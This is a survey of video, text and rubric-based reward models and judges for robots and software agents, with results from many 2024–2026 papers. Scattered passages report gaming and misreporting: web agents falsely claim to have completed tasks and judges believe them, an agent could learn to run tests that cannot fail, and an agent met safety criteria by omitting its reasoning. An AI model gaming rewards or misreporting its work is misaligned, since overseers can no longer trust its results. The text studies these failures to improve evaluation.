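A household robot that learns from Alice's behaviour will mostly have to observe her through a camera. The usual *success detector*, which evaluates a task from the last image alone, must produce the same result whether she carried a cup across the carpet or around it. A larger network or more training data can't change that. Adding the first image doesn't help either if both trips began in the same place.

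Showing the detector every frame would solve the problem in principle. But in 2024, Hwang and colleagues judged this too resource-intensive and often redundant, and vision-language models at the time mainly handled single images.

### A path drawn on the last frame

MotIF gives the model a single image with the robot's path drawn on it. A person marks one point in the first frame, usually on the gripper or the object it is moving. Software tracks that point to the end of the video and draws its path over the last frame, as a line that changes from white to green and ends in a red circle. The model also receives the task and a description of the wanted motion, such as "make a detour to the left of the table". It outputs 1 if the path matches the description and 0 if it doesn't.

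In a picture of Alice at the door, such a line would show whether she crossed the carpet. But MotIF only checks a preference that someone has already put into words. To find out what Alice wants, a robot could try several descriptions and keep the ones that match all her walks.

Hwang and colleagues compared the single line with two fuller records of the motion. One is *optical flow*, which draws the paths of all visible tracked points in different colours. The other is a *storyboard*, which tiles two, four or nine frames into one picture.

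Their dataset has 653 demonstrations by people and 369 by a remotely operated robot, in 13 task categories with two to five motions each. They trained an open vision-language model, LLaVA, on all the human demonstrations and 100 of the robot ones. For each demonstration, they paired the picture with its own description as a positive example, and with the ten descriptions worded least like the correct one as negative examples.

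A model that always answers yes to such examples has a *recall* of 100%, because it finds every correct motion, but a *precision* of 9%, because only one in 11 of its yes answers is right. On 134 new robot demonstrations, MotIF beat GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the original LLaVA by at least 56.1% in recall. For precision, Hwang and colleagues report a lead of 280% or more in their results and "at least twice" in their abstract.

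Most of this lead probably comes from the training, not the line. The same model trained on last frames without a line had a recall below 80%, and drawing the line improved it by only 12.7%. The scene alone may rule out many descriptions. The least similar descriptions often belong to other tasks, and a model can reject a description of hair brushing for a robot in a corridor without seeing the robot's path. A harder test would use only descriptions that suit the scene, such as passing the laptop on the left or on the right.

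The fuller records did worse on the new demonstrations. Optical flow had worked well on the validation set, but its many coloured lines can hide the objects that matter. Storyboards lose detail because the model reads images of 336 × 336 pixels, which leaves about 112 × 112 for each frame of a nine-frame storyboard.

One drawn path leaves out a lot:

- It is flat, so a hand passing over the laptop may look the same as a hand touching it.
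- It follows one point, so it doesn't show that the cup tilted or that the robot's elbow knocked over the vase.
- It shows order but hardly any timing. A ten-second wait for Alice to pass takes up no length on the line.
- It shows no force, so a gentle brush stroke and a painful one look alike.
- Repeated strokes cover one another, and tracking can fail when something blocks the camera's view.

Alice's carpet suits the method because the preference is about where something went on a visible floor. A fixed camera also matters because the line has to match the scene in the last frame.

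General models can now take video as input. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announced that Google had switched its robotics model from snapshots to raw video for detecting success and failure, so that it would catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task.

### Reward models that watch the whole video

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare videos without human judgements. The model uses the usual comparison formula, but gives each video a single score for a given instruction instead of adding up rewards for its steps.

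The labels follow from how the videos were made. For each simulated robot-arm task, a program produced expert runs, runs that stopped after half the stages, and runs of random movement. When two runs are of the same task, the better one is preferred if the instruction describes that task, and they tie if it describes another. A run of the requested task is preferred to a run of any other task, even if the first is random and the second is expert. This last rule is odd, because if someone wants a drawer opened, a robot moving randomly in front of it has helped no more than one that expertly opens a window.

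After the model was trained on 45 tasks, its labels for five new tasks agreed with the official reward 97.4% of the time. Agents using 100 of these labels per task succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for agents using labels from the official reward. Liu and colleagues suspect that the official reward describes some tasks badly. Luck may also have contributed, since on window opening the two sets of labels agreed 98% of the time, yet agents succeeded 69.7% of the time with the model's labels and 62.4% with the official reward's.

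An expert run, a half-finished run and a random run will usually end in different states, so a model could learn most of these labels from the last frame. The results therefore provide little evidence about preferences for how a task is done.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, ask for a grade from 1 to 5 instead of a comparison. In simulation, robots learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes or no. The model watches a video of the whole episode and applies this scale:

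| Score | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements violated |
| 4 | The right region and intent, with one minor requirement missed |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The model receives the whole video, but the rating scale covers only the end of it. A robot that crosses the carpet to bring Alice her lemonade gets a 5 unless the instruction mentions the carpet.

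Public collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress if the instruction is to clean the pot. With a smaller set of real successes and failures that people had graded, this gave 45,072 training examples. People checked all 2,831 test examples.

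The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Individual errors can be much larger than these averages. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which introduces a competing model, the larger RoboReward model gives a 5 to a failed episode that deserves a 1, and the smaller one gives it a 4.

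Training the smaller model without the manufactured failures raised its overall error from 0.85 to 1.45. Lee and colleagues conclude that these examples are necessary for a general-purpose reward model. But on the real graded episodes, the error was 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. The rest of the test set contains failures manufactured in the same way, so the overall improvement may partly reflect training on similar examples.

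The scores were still good enough to train a real robot arm. The table shows success over 20 trials after training on each source of reward.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

### Learning from failures without grading them

It is easy to rank a successful attempt above a failed one, even though it is hard to say how far the failed one got. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons to train their model, Robometer, on failures that nobody has graded. The model learns jointly to predict how far along the task is at each frame, whether it has succeeded yet, and which of two videos does the task better.

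loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

For an expert demonstration of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. Failed attempts have no such target, and the model learns from them only by comparing pairs of videos. The pairs come from three sources: attempts of different quality at one task, videos of different tasks, and expert videos compared with versions in which part of the action runs backwards. The training data, RBM-1M, has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. The model sees eight frames from each video in a pair, so it cannot use length as a clue to quality.

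For the main test, the researchers collected 976 trajectories at three institutions. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A τ of 1 means the model ordered every pair correctly, and −1 means it reversed them all. Robometer scored 0.64 and the two RoboReward models 0.50 and 0.47. RoboReward has only five possible scores, so ties may account for some of the gap. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained on the same data as RoboReward.

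Removing parts of the training shows where the improvement came from. It also exposes a weakness in *value-order correlation*, a popular test that measures whether predicted progress rises from frame to frame in a successful video.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

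The ability to rank attempts doubled, while value-order correlation hardly changed. A score that only tracked elapsed time would have a perfect value-order correlation, whatever the robot did.

On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward's raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer also detected failures better on 100 new attempts, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81, against 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

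None of the three sources of comparisons covers a preference like Alice's. If one successful delivery crosses the carpet and another goes around it, Robometer's training provides no basis for ranking one above the other. Robometer could learn such a preference, because its comparison format allows any pair, but someone would have to supply pairs that differ only in the route.

### Long tasks, where progress can fall

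To attach a table leg, a robot must pick up the leg, insert it into a hole and screw it tight. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, found that earlier video rewards tend to give too much weight to picking up the leg and too little to the other steps. Their method, REDS, starts from demonstrations in which a person or a program has marked the current subtask at every moment. The reward is the number of the current subtask, so it goes up by one each time the robot finishes a step.

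REDS's training has three parts. The first matches the learned reward to this staircase of rewards, ignoring differences that don't change the best behaviour, as Jenner and Gleave's simplification does. The second makes later frames within a subtask score higher, because a flat step gives the robot no guidance until it reaches the next one. The third trains the model to represent each stretch of video similarly to a written description of its subtask. When the robot acts on its own, REDS picks the description closest to the recent video and calculates the reward for that subtask.

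Unsuccessful attempts come without subtask labels, so REDS adds them itself. If the video at any point matches the chosen subtask description less well than the expert videos did, REDS treats that subtask as failed and gives the rest of the attempt that subtask's label. Later movements then cannot earn credit for subtasks the robot never reached. Agents trained with REDS did better on simulated arm tasks than agents trained with competing video rewards, and REDS also worked for real furniture assembly. Anyone supervising the robot can read a description such as "inserting the leg" beside the score and see at once if the description is wrong.

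REDS does not model a robot that drops the leg, picks it up again and carries on. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers. Every recording ends in success, so a detector that uses only the last image would miss all the mistakes.

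Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something was going wrong. Wang and colleagues turned these marks into a progress curve. Each stage covers a fixed share of the total, and progress rises steadily through it until a mistake begins. It then falls by β per frame:

β = min(α, v / L)

Here α is the rate at which progress had been rising, v is the progress when the mistake began, and L is the number of frames the mistake lasted. After the mistake, progress rises faster to reach the end of the stage on time.

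Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and takes progress from 25% to 50%, an average of 0.25 percentage points per frame. After 40 frames at that rate, progress has reached 35%. The robot then fumbles for 20 frames, and progress falls to 30%. Progress must now rise by 0.5 points per frame over the remaining 40 frames to reach 50%.

How far the progress curve falls depends on how long a mistake lasts, not how serious it is. A two-second drop that cracks a bottle lowers the curve as much as a harmless two-second fumble. The researchers call the curve a proxy and are publishing the original marks so that others can define progress differently.

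Value-order correlation penalises a model for correctly reporting that progress has fallen. If true progress over five frames is 10%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 100%, a perfect estimate has a rank correlation of 0.9 with time, while an estimate that rises at every frame scores 1. Wang and colleagues therefore compare estimates with true progress.

Their own estimator, REMORA, addresses another difficulty of long tasks, which is that different stages can look the same. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot picking up and placing several objects, where the first pick looks nearly the same as the second. If an image could show either 20% or 60% progress, a model might report the average, 40%, which is wrong either way. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress.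 It then reports the peak closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, reporting the nearest peak instead of the median reduced the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points. SARM, an earlier stage-based method trained on the same curves, had an error of 3.5 points and put moments in the right order slightly more often. REMORA's lead was larger on parcels, at 1.1 against 1.8 points, but only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contained a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle recordings. The averages also cover every frame, most of which show the robot doing nothing wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well either method tracks mistakes.

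### How the newest models perform

RoboReward and Robometer beat general models that are now old. *FLORA* (2026), published in October, reports newer results on both benchmarks. The first column gives the average error on RoboReward's scale of 1 to 5, and the second gives Kendall's τ on Robometer's new trajectories.

| Model | Average error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.55 | 0.82 |
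| Kimi K3 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| RoboReward | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.40 | 0.72 |

GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, now beats both specialised models on both measures. Flora-Rewarder, the specialised model the paper introduces, has the lowest error but ranks attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra. The specialised models' published scores come from their own test procedures, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and Flora-Rewarder all score above 0.99 on value-order correlation for the same new trajectories, so that test barely distinguishes them.

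Better averages don't show what a model rewards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 real robot videos, including sets of contrasting cases. In some, the robot makes the right movement without the right effect, or puts an object in the wrong place. In others, it makes progress and then loses it. The strongest models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough for choosing or filtering them. Scores given during an attempt were less trustworthy because they followed the course of the action more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress.

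A model like this may already be good enough to pick the best of ten recorded deliveries. Training a robot on the score is riskier, because the robot will learn to do whatever the score overvalues. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

### What a progress score explains

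Alice can't tell from a progress score of 0.6 what the robot still has to do or what it did wrong. Even RoboReward's written scale doesn't settle this, since a 3 can mean that the robot met one requirement badly or several only slightly. A curve of the score over time is more useful. If it drops when the robot lets go of a marker, as Robometer's did in one recording, Alice knows which part of the video to watch, though she still has to work out the reason for the drop herself.

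The score also has no fixed meaning across models. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can represent the share of the task completed, the likelihood of success or the similarity to a goal. It may help a robot learn without measuring progress accurately, so a rising success rate does not show that the score measures what its label suggests.

A text description contains more information than a number, and data from the robot's own sensors can make it more precise with almost no extra effort. In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* by Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025), a vision-language model received every twentieth image of a simulated robot arm, together with the arm's joint angles, gripper opening and hand position. The model captioned each image, summarised the captions in groups of five, and then summarised the whole task.

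In 22 recordings of door opening and placing a cereal box in a bin, sensor data added details to the captions, such as "downward" and which of four bins the box went into. The average final caption grew from 25 words to 35. For door opening, the sensor data made no difference to naming the object or the action, which the images already showed. The same captions can divide a task into subtasks, with a new subtask starting wherever two neighbouring captions differ enough. This method sometimes put a boundary where only the wording had changed.

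The experiment is small and used GPT-4V, which is now several generations old, so the idea is worth trying again. Joint angles would show that a cup was tilted, which a path drawn on the last frame doesn't show. If the record also included motor torques, a caption could include how hard the robot pressed, which people watching Christiano and colleagues' clips couldn't see.

A caption explains a score only if the score depends on the caption. Vision-language models given the instruction and the video together tend to rate the robot as successful whether or not it was. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at *unfolding* the shirt. The model wrote a short program that gave credit for any change between frames.

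Their method separates describing from scoring:

1. A model lists the objects in the scene, whether or not they matter for the task.
2. A second call describes what the robot does with those objects, without knowing the instruction.
3. A third call reads the instruction and the description but does not see the video. It writes down what success would look like, then scores each moment against that.

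With GPT-6 Astra, this approach beat all the specialised and prompted models it was compared with on three benchmarks, without robot-specific training. Memmel and colleagues report success rates 95%, 15% and 45% higher than with competing reward models in three real robot-learning tasks.

Separating the description from the scoring is at least as valuable to Alice as the accuracy. The scoring step receives only text, so any wrong score must come from the description, the success criterion or how the model applied the criterion to the description. Alice can read the first two. If she reads in the description that the robot crossed the carpet, and the criterion covers only the lemonade, she can add the carpet to the criterion.

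Her correction works only if the description mentions the carpet. To save time, the method typically uses eight frames per video. In a one-minute delivery, the frames are more than eight seconds apart, so a robot could cross the carpet between two of them.

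## Text, screenshots and rubrics for judging software agents

A software agent leaves a much better record of its behaviour than a robot does. When an agent shops online for Alice, every click and typed word is already text, so nobody has to reconstruct its actions from video. But the final state can still reveal little. The last page shows "order confirmed" whether or not the agent signed Alice up for a newsletter along the way, just as a robot's last camera image doesn't show whether it walked across the carpet.

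A *judge* is a model that reads the record of an agent's run and assesses whether the run was good or successful. The full record of a long run can be more than a model can usefully read at once, so someone has to decide what to show it.

### What the judge gets to see

The table lists the usual options. An *accessibility tree* is a text outline of the buttons, links and labels on a page, which browsers also provide to screen readers. The last column gives the number of model calls for a run with 50 screenshots.

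| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | The last page as a person would see it | All earlier pages | 1 |
| Caption of the final screenshot | The last page in words | Details the captioner left out | 2 |
| Accessibility tree of the final page | The page's structure, including some hidden attributes | Pictures and layout | 1 |
| Action list | Every click and typed word | How the pages responded | 1 |
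| Change summaries | How each page differed from the one before | Changes the summariser ignored | 50 |
| Key screenshots | Pages that seem relevant to the task | Pages that seem irrelevant | 52 |

Designers often combine the action list with one of the other options, and many add the agent's written reasons for its actions. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on 1,302 runs by four web agents. Six experts had labelled the runs for success, repetition, and unnecessary actions that could have side effects. On a subset of runs with two sets of labels, the experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

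A caption worked as well as the screenshot itself. When GPT-4o judged runs from captions, 67.7% of those it called successful really were, compared with 67.6% when it used screenshots. Change summaries did worse, despite the extra work of producing them. Llama 3.3 had a precision of 52.5% with summaries of the whole run and 67.7% with only the final page's tree. The two judges also used different prompts and scales, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

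The cleanest comparison uses one judge, GPT-4o mini, and changes only what it sees of the final page. All figures are percentages.

| Final page shown as | Success: precision | Success: recall | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall | Repetition: precision | Repetition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7 | 73.9 | 7.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 59.1 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 6.6 | 31.9 | 92.3 | 18.5 |
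| Tree | 61.5 | 86.1 | 7.2 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 | 6.5 | 31.9 | 92.5 | 16.8 |

Showing the judge the final page raised its precision on success by at most four points, though the accessibility tree helped it find more of the real successes. The screenshot made the judge worse at detecting repetition. Repeated actions, such as clicking the same dead button six times, appear in the action list, but a judge that also saw the final page missed most of these loops. Lù and colleagues suspect that extra information can distract a judge.

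The side-effect columns matter most to Alice because an unwanted newsletter is a side effect. At 7.2% precision, about 13 of every 14 alarms were false. Side effects were rare, which makes high precision difficult. The judge that saw no final page raised about 10.6 alarms for every real case. It can't have raised more alarms than there were runs, so at most about 9% of runs had side effects. A judge that flagged every run might have been about as precise.

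Many web benchmarks use hand-written rules instead of judges. The rules check things like the agent's answer or the address of the last page. Compared with expert judgments, they had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Such mistakes can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena benchmark, GPT-4o completed 25.6% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL completed 29.5% according to the rules, but 42.3% and 33.3% according to the experts.

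The judges instead counted some failed runs as successes, often because they accepted the agent's claims. In one run, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it.

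These results date from early 2025, and all the models are now several generations old. A stronger judge would probably detect that the cereal wasn't bought, but it couldn't detect a newsletter that appears nowhere in its evidence.

### Picking the screenshots that matter

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced WebJudge, which looks for the useful moments in a long run. It works in three steps:

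1. A model reads the task and lists its key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the action list, and answers "success" or "failure".

Xue and colleagues had six agents attempt 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and at least two people labelled every run. The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed with the people. Operator, an agent from OpenAI, has its own columns because its runs were long, often with more than 100 screenshots.

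| Evidence | GPT-4o, all agents | GPT-4o, Operator | o4-mini, all agents | o4-mini, Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot and actions | 79.4% | 71.7% | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| All screenshots and the agent's answer | 73.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Key screenshots and actions (WebJudge) | 83.6% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 83.7% |

When most runs fail, agreement rates overstate how well a judge performs. Four of the agents succeeded about 30% of the time, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people on about 70% of their runs. Operator succeeded 61.3% of the time, which makes it a harder test. On its runs, WebJudge beat the final-screenshot judge by about 10 points with either model. On SeeAct, one of the agents that usually failed, WebJudge's lead with GPT-4o was only 2 points.

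WebJudge needs a model call for every screenshot. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a small model to rate the screenshots, leaving two calls to a large model per run. Agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%, and remained high on three agents whose runs the small model had not trained on.

On the runs from AgentRewardBench, WebJudge with o4-mini reached a precision of 82.0%, close to that of the hand-written rules. It was also nearly as strict, judging the Claude 3.7 agent successful on 33.3% of WebArena tasks, compared with 30.8% for the rules and 55.1% for the experts.

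WebJudge ignores the agent's reasoning and its final answer, because agents often claim things that didn't happen. This should prevent mistakes like the one about the second row. But WebJudge may also pass an agent that found the right price and then told Alice the wrong one.

Choosing screenshots by relevance to the task is a bigger problem for unstated preferences. If Alice asked for a birthday cake, a screenshot of a page with a ticked newsletter box probably gets a low relevance rating, so WebJudge drops it before the final judgement. The D&A method for robot videos avoids this by describing everything first and reading the instruction afterwards. A web judge could do the same, since it has to describe every screenshot anyway.

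### A whole run in one sentence

A programmer can write rules that turn a run into a short description, instead of choosing what to show. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for small grid worlds with a method called LLM4PG. In one world, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The rules record whether it succeeded, how long it took and how often it dropped the key. One description includes "it took 500 steps totally and it dropped the key 67 times".

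A language model reads two such descriptions and answers 0 if the first run is better, 1 if the second is, and 2 for a tie. A small neural network then learns a reward from these answers using the usual comparison formula, plus a penalty that keeps the rewards small. Agents trained on this reward learned the key task in about 50,000 steps, less than half as many as with the original reward.

Shen and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying the agent should drop the key exactly three times. The agents learned to do roughly that and still opened the door. An open door doesn't show how often the agent dropped the key, so checking only whether the door was open would miss this preference.

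The method worked because the rules already counted dropped keys. The reward network receives only the numbers for success, steps and drops. If Alice wanted the agent to stay off certain squares, two runs that differed only in their route would have identical descriptions, and the network could not learn her preference from any number of comparisons. However, the person who wrote the rules knows exactly which preferences the system can learn.

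The choice of numbers to record may matter more than the language model. In a second world, the agent has to cross a strip of lava, and the rules also record whether it fell in and whether it got across. The original reward is 0 for every failure, so an agent that crosses the strip but then fails gets no credit for its progress. The hand-written alternative in the experiment was a weak comparison because it penalised failed runs by the number of steps they took, so falling into the lava straight away scored better than exploring. A few lines of code using the same four numbers might have done as well as the language model.

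### Scoring each step against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for scoring a whole run or a single step. It assigns credit in a form that a person can read.

Step scores are most useful when agents almost never succeed. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small language model failed 96.5% of its attempts early in training. The usual training method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. In 85.6% of the groups, every attempt had failed, so the results gave GRPO no basis for ranking them. Yet human annotators and GPT-4o judged 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts useful, although an action could count as useful just by being valid.

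TRCA scores each step with three kinds of rule. *Evidence* rules reward finding relevant information, *execution* rules reward doing part of the task, and *invalidity* rules penalise commands that fail or achieve nothing. A language model writes 15 rules for each benchmark before training. Ordinary code then fills in each task's details and checks the rules, so training needs no judge.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to put two pencils in a drawer. The evidence and execution columns each show one point if the step met any rule of that kind. The last column counts the rules met for the first time. The agent broke no invalidity rules.

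| Step | What happened | Evidence | Execution | New rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Went to the desk and saw a pencil | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Took the pencil | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Went to the drawer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Put the pencil in | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Returned to the desk and found no more pencils | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Went to the side table and saw two pencils | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Took one of them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
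| 8 | Returned to the drawer and saw the first pencil | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Put the second pencil in | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The actual training reward counts individual rules and gives more weight to new ones:

reward = 0.2 × (credit for all rules met) + 0.8 × (credit for rules met for the first time)

Penalties for invalid actions count towards the first part. Suppose each rule is worth 0.2. Step 1 meets two new rules and earns 0.4. Step 3 meets one new rule and one old one, and earns 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24. If the agent made a pointless trip back to the side table after step 8, it would still earn 0.04 for arriving there.

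Rewarding only new rules would remove that small incentive to wander, but it lowered success from 92.0% to 88.3% on ALFWorld, the household benchmark this example comes from. Removing the reward for new rules instead of the other part hurt more.

With the smaller of two models, TRCA succeeded on 92.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4% of tasks in a simulated web shop, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% for GRPO. The strongest competitor, which also assigns credit to steps, reached 91.7% and 75.5%. Over three training runs, TRCA's 0.3-point lead over that competitor on ALFWorld could easily be due to chance, but its 2.9-point lead in the web shop is more convincing.

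All the rules in the pencil example concern progress, so an agent that left all the other drawers in the house open would get the same score. Adding a rule about open drawers would be easy, but someone would have to think of it.

### Criteria written from observed failures

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has a judge look for such problems in the runs themselves. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads a task and six attempts at it, then writes criteria covering what the task requires and how the attempts went wrong. It marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion, or as not applicable, and names the steps responsible. DRACO drops any criterion that every attempt passed, because that criterion can't distinguish between them.

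With p passes and f failures, an attempt's reward is

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

GRPO turns this into an *advantage* A, which is positive if the attempt beat its group's average. DRACO then distributes A among the steps. A step's quality Q is the pass rate of the criteria that name it. Its weight is Q if A is positive and 1 − Q if A is negative, so credit for a good attempt goes mostly to its good steps, and blame for a bad attempt goes mostly to its bad steps.

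Suppose an agent pays a bill for Alice in three steps of equal length. First it finds the right invoice, which passes two criteria. Next it checks the amount but not the due date, which passes one criterion and fails another. Then it prints her password in a log, which fails a fifth criterion. The attempt's reward is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and the steps have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the attempt did better than its group, with A = 1, the steps receive 2, 1 and 0. If it did worse, with A = −1, they receive 0, −1 and −2. The average of the three values is A in both cases.

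In the better attempt, printing the password earns 0 instead of a penalty, because DRACO never gives a step the opposite sign to its attempt. The agent therefore learns to avoid the leak only from attempts that score below average. This is still safer than Hindsight PRIOR, whose targets can reward breaking a vase during an otherwise good delivery.

An agent can complete a task and still leave a password in a log, so a test of the result alone may miss the leak. Gandhi and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed list of 21 criteria for comparison, and one criterion was protecting secret values. At the start of training, agents passed that criterion less than 20% of the time.

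The table shows success on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which programs check the result of each task. DRACO doesn't use those checks in training. The challenge tasks involve unfamiliar apps.

| Training reward | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| AppWorld's own checks | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed criteria with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
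| New criteria for each task | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| New criteria with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% |

On normal tasks, step credit helped most when the criteria were specific to the task, probably because a general criterion rarely points to a particular step. The fixed criteria also became too easy. After 25 training steps, agents passed about 95% of them and could learn little more from the reward.

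The gains from DRACO's two components are less certain than the overall gain from training on rubrics. On challenge tasks, DRACO beat the fixed criteria by only one point. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the evaluations but did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few points may not reappear in a new run. Even random rewards raised success on normal tasks to 74.0%, which accounts for over a quarter of DRACO's improvement.

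### Predicting the result before the run ends

A coding agent may work for hours before anyone can test its program. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to predict the test result from the first part of the run. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), compares several unfinished attempts at the same task and writes a weighted rubric for that stage of the run. Signs of progress include reproducing the bug and testing an edit, while repeatedly browsing the same files is a bad sign. A judge scores each attempt on every criterion, citing evidence, and the weighted average is the attempt's score. CER also retrieves lessons from earlier tasks where a judge ranked attempts wrongly.

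The ideal score is the probability that the run will eventually pass its tests, which is an expectation about the future, like V in the models of how people judge short clips. A correct ranking of the attempts is enough for CER to decide which ones to continue, so it doesn't need the exact probability.

The experiments used 500 real software problems, with up to eight attempts at each. The table shows how many problems the agent solved when each method chose the attempt to submit.

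| Choice of attempt | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best competing method | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

CER closes about half the gap between random and perfect choice. With Nemotron, its lowest-token setting beat the best competitor while using about 15% as many tokens, because CER doesn't have to finish every attempt.

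Yao and colleagues also used early scores to train a smaller agent, which then solved 51.6% of problems. An agent trained on complete runs and real test results solved 49.7%, and its training used about twice as many tokens. But a stronger model wrote the training rubrics using test results from earlier runs, so this version of CER still needs tests beforehand.

During training, the rubric scores ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the test results only 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that the rubric predicts test results well. Rewarding signs of progress may also teach an agent to produce those signs without making progress. For example, an agent that gets credit for testing its edits might learn to run tests that can't fail.

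### Is the written rubric the one the model applied?

If Alice reads "protects secret values" beside a score of 0.9, she needs to know whether that description produced the score. With TRCA, ordinary code checks the rules, so she can inspect what produced the score.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the same approach to teaching agents to use tools safely. Code checks every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused a request, which a judge model decides. For one model, this training cut the average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%; the score was 26.0% when a single safety model judged each run instead. The model's score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

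Code can still fail to match its description. In the pencil example, an execution rule gives credit for any successful move to the desk, the side table or the drawer. Going to the desk scored 1 in step 1, but the same move in step 5 has an execution score of 0, even though it meets the rule. The mismatch may come from a mistake in the write-up rather than in the program, and readers can find it only because both the rule and the scores are published. Agents can also satisfy a rule without doing what its author meant. Loye and colleagues added a penalty for empty reasoning because an agent could meet the safety criteria by leaving its reasoning out.

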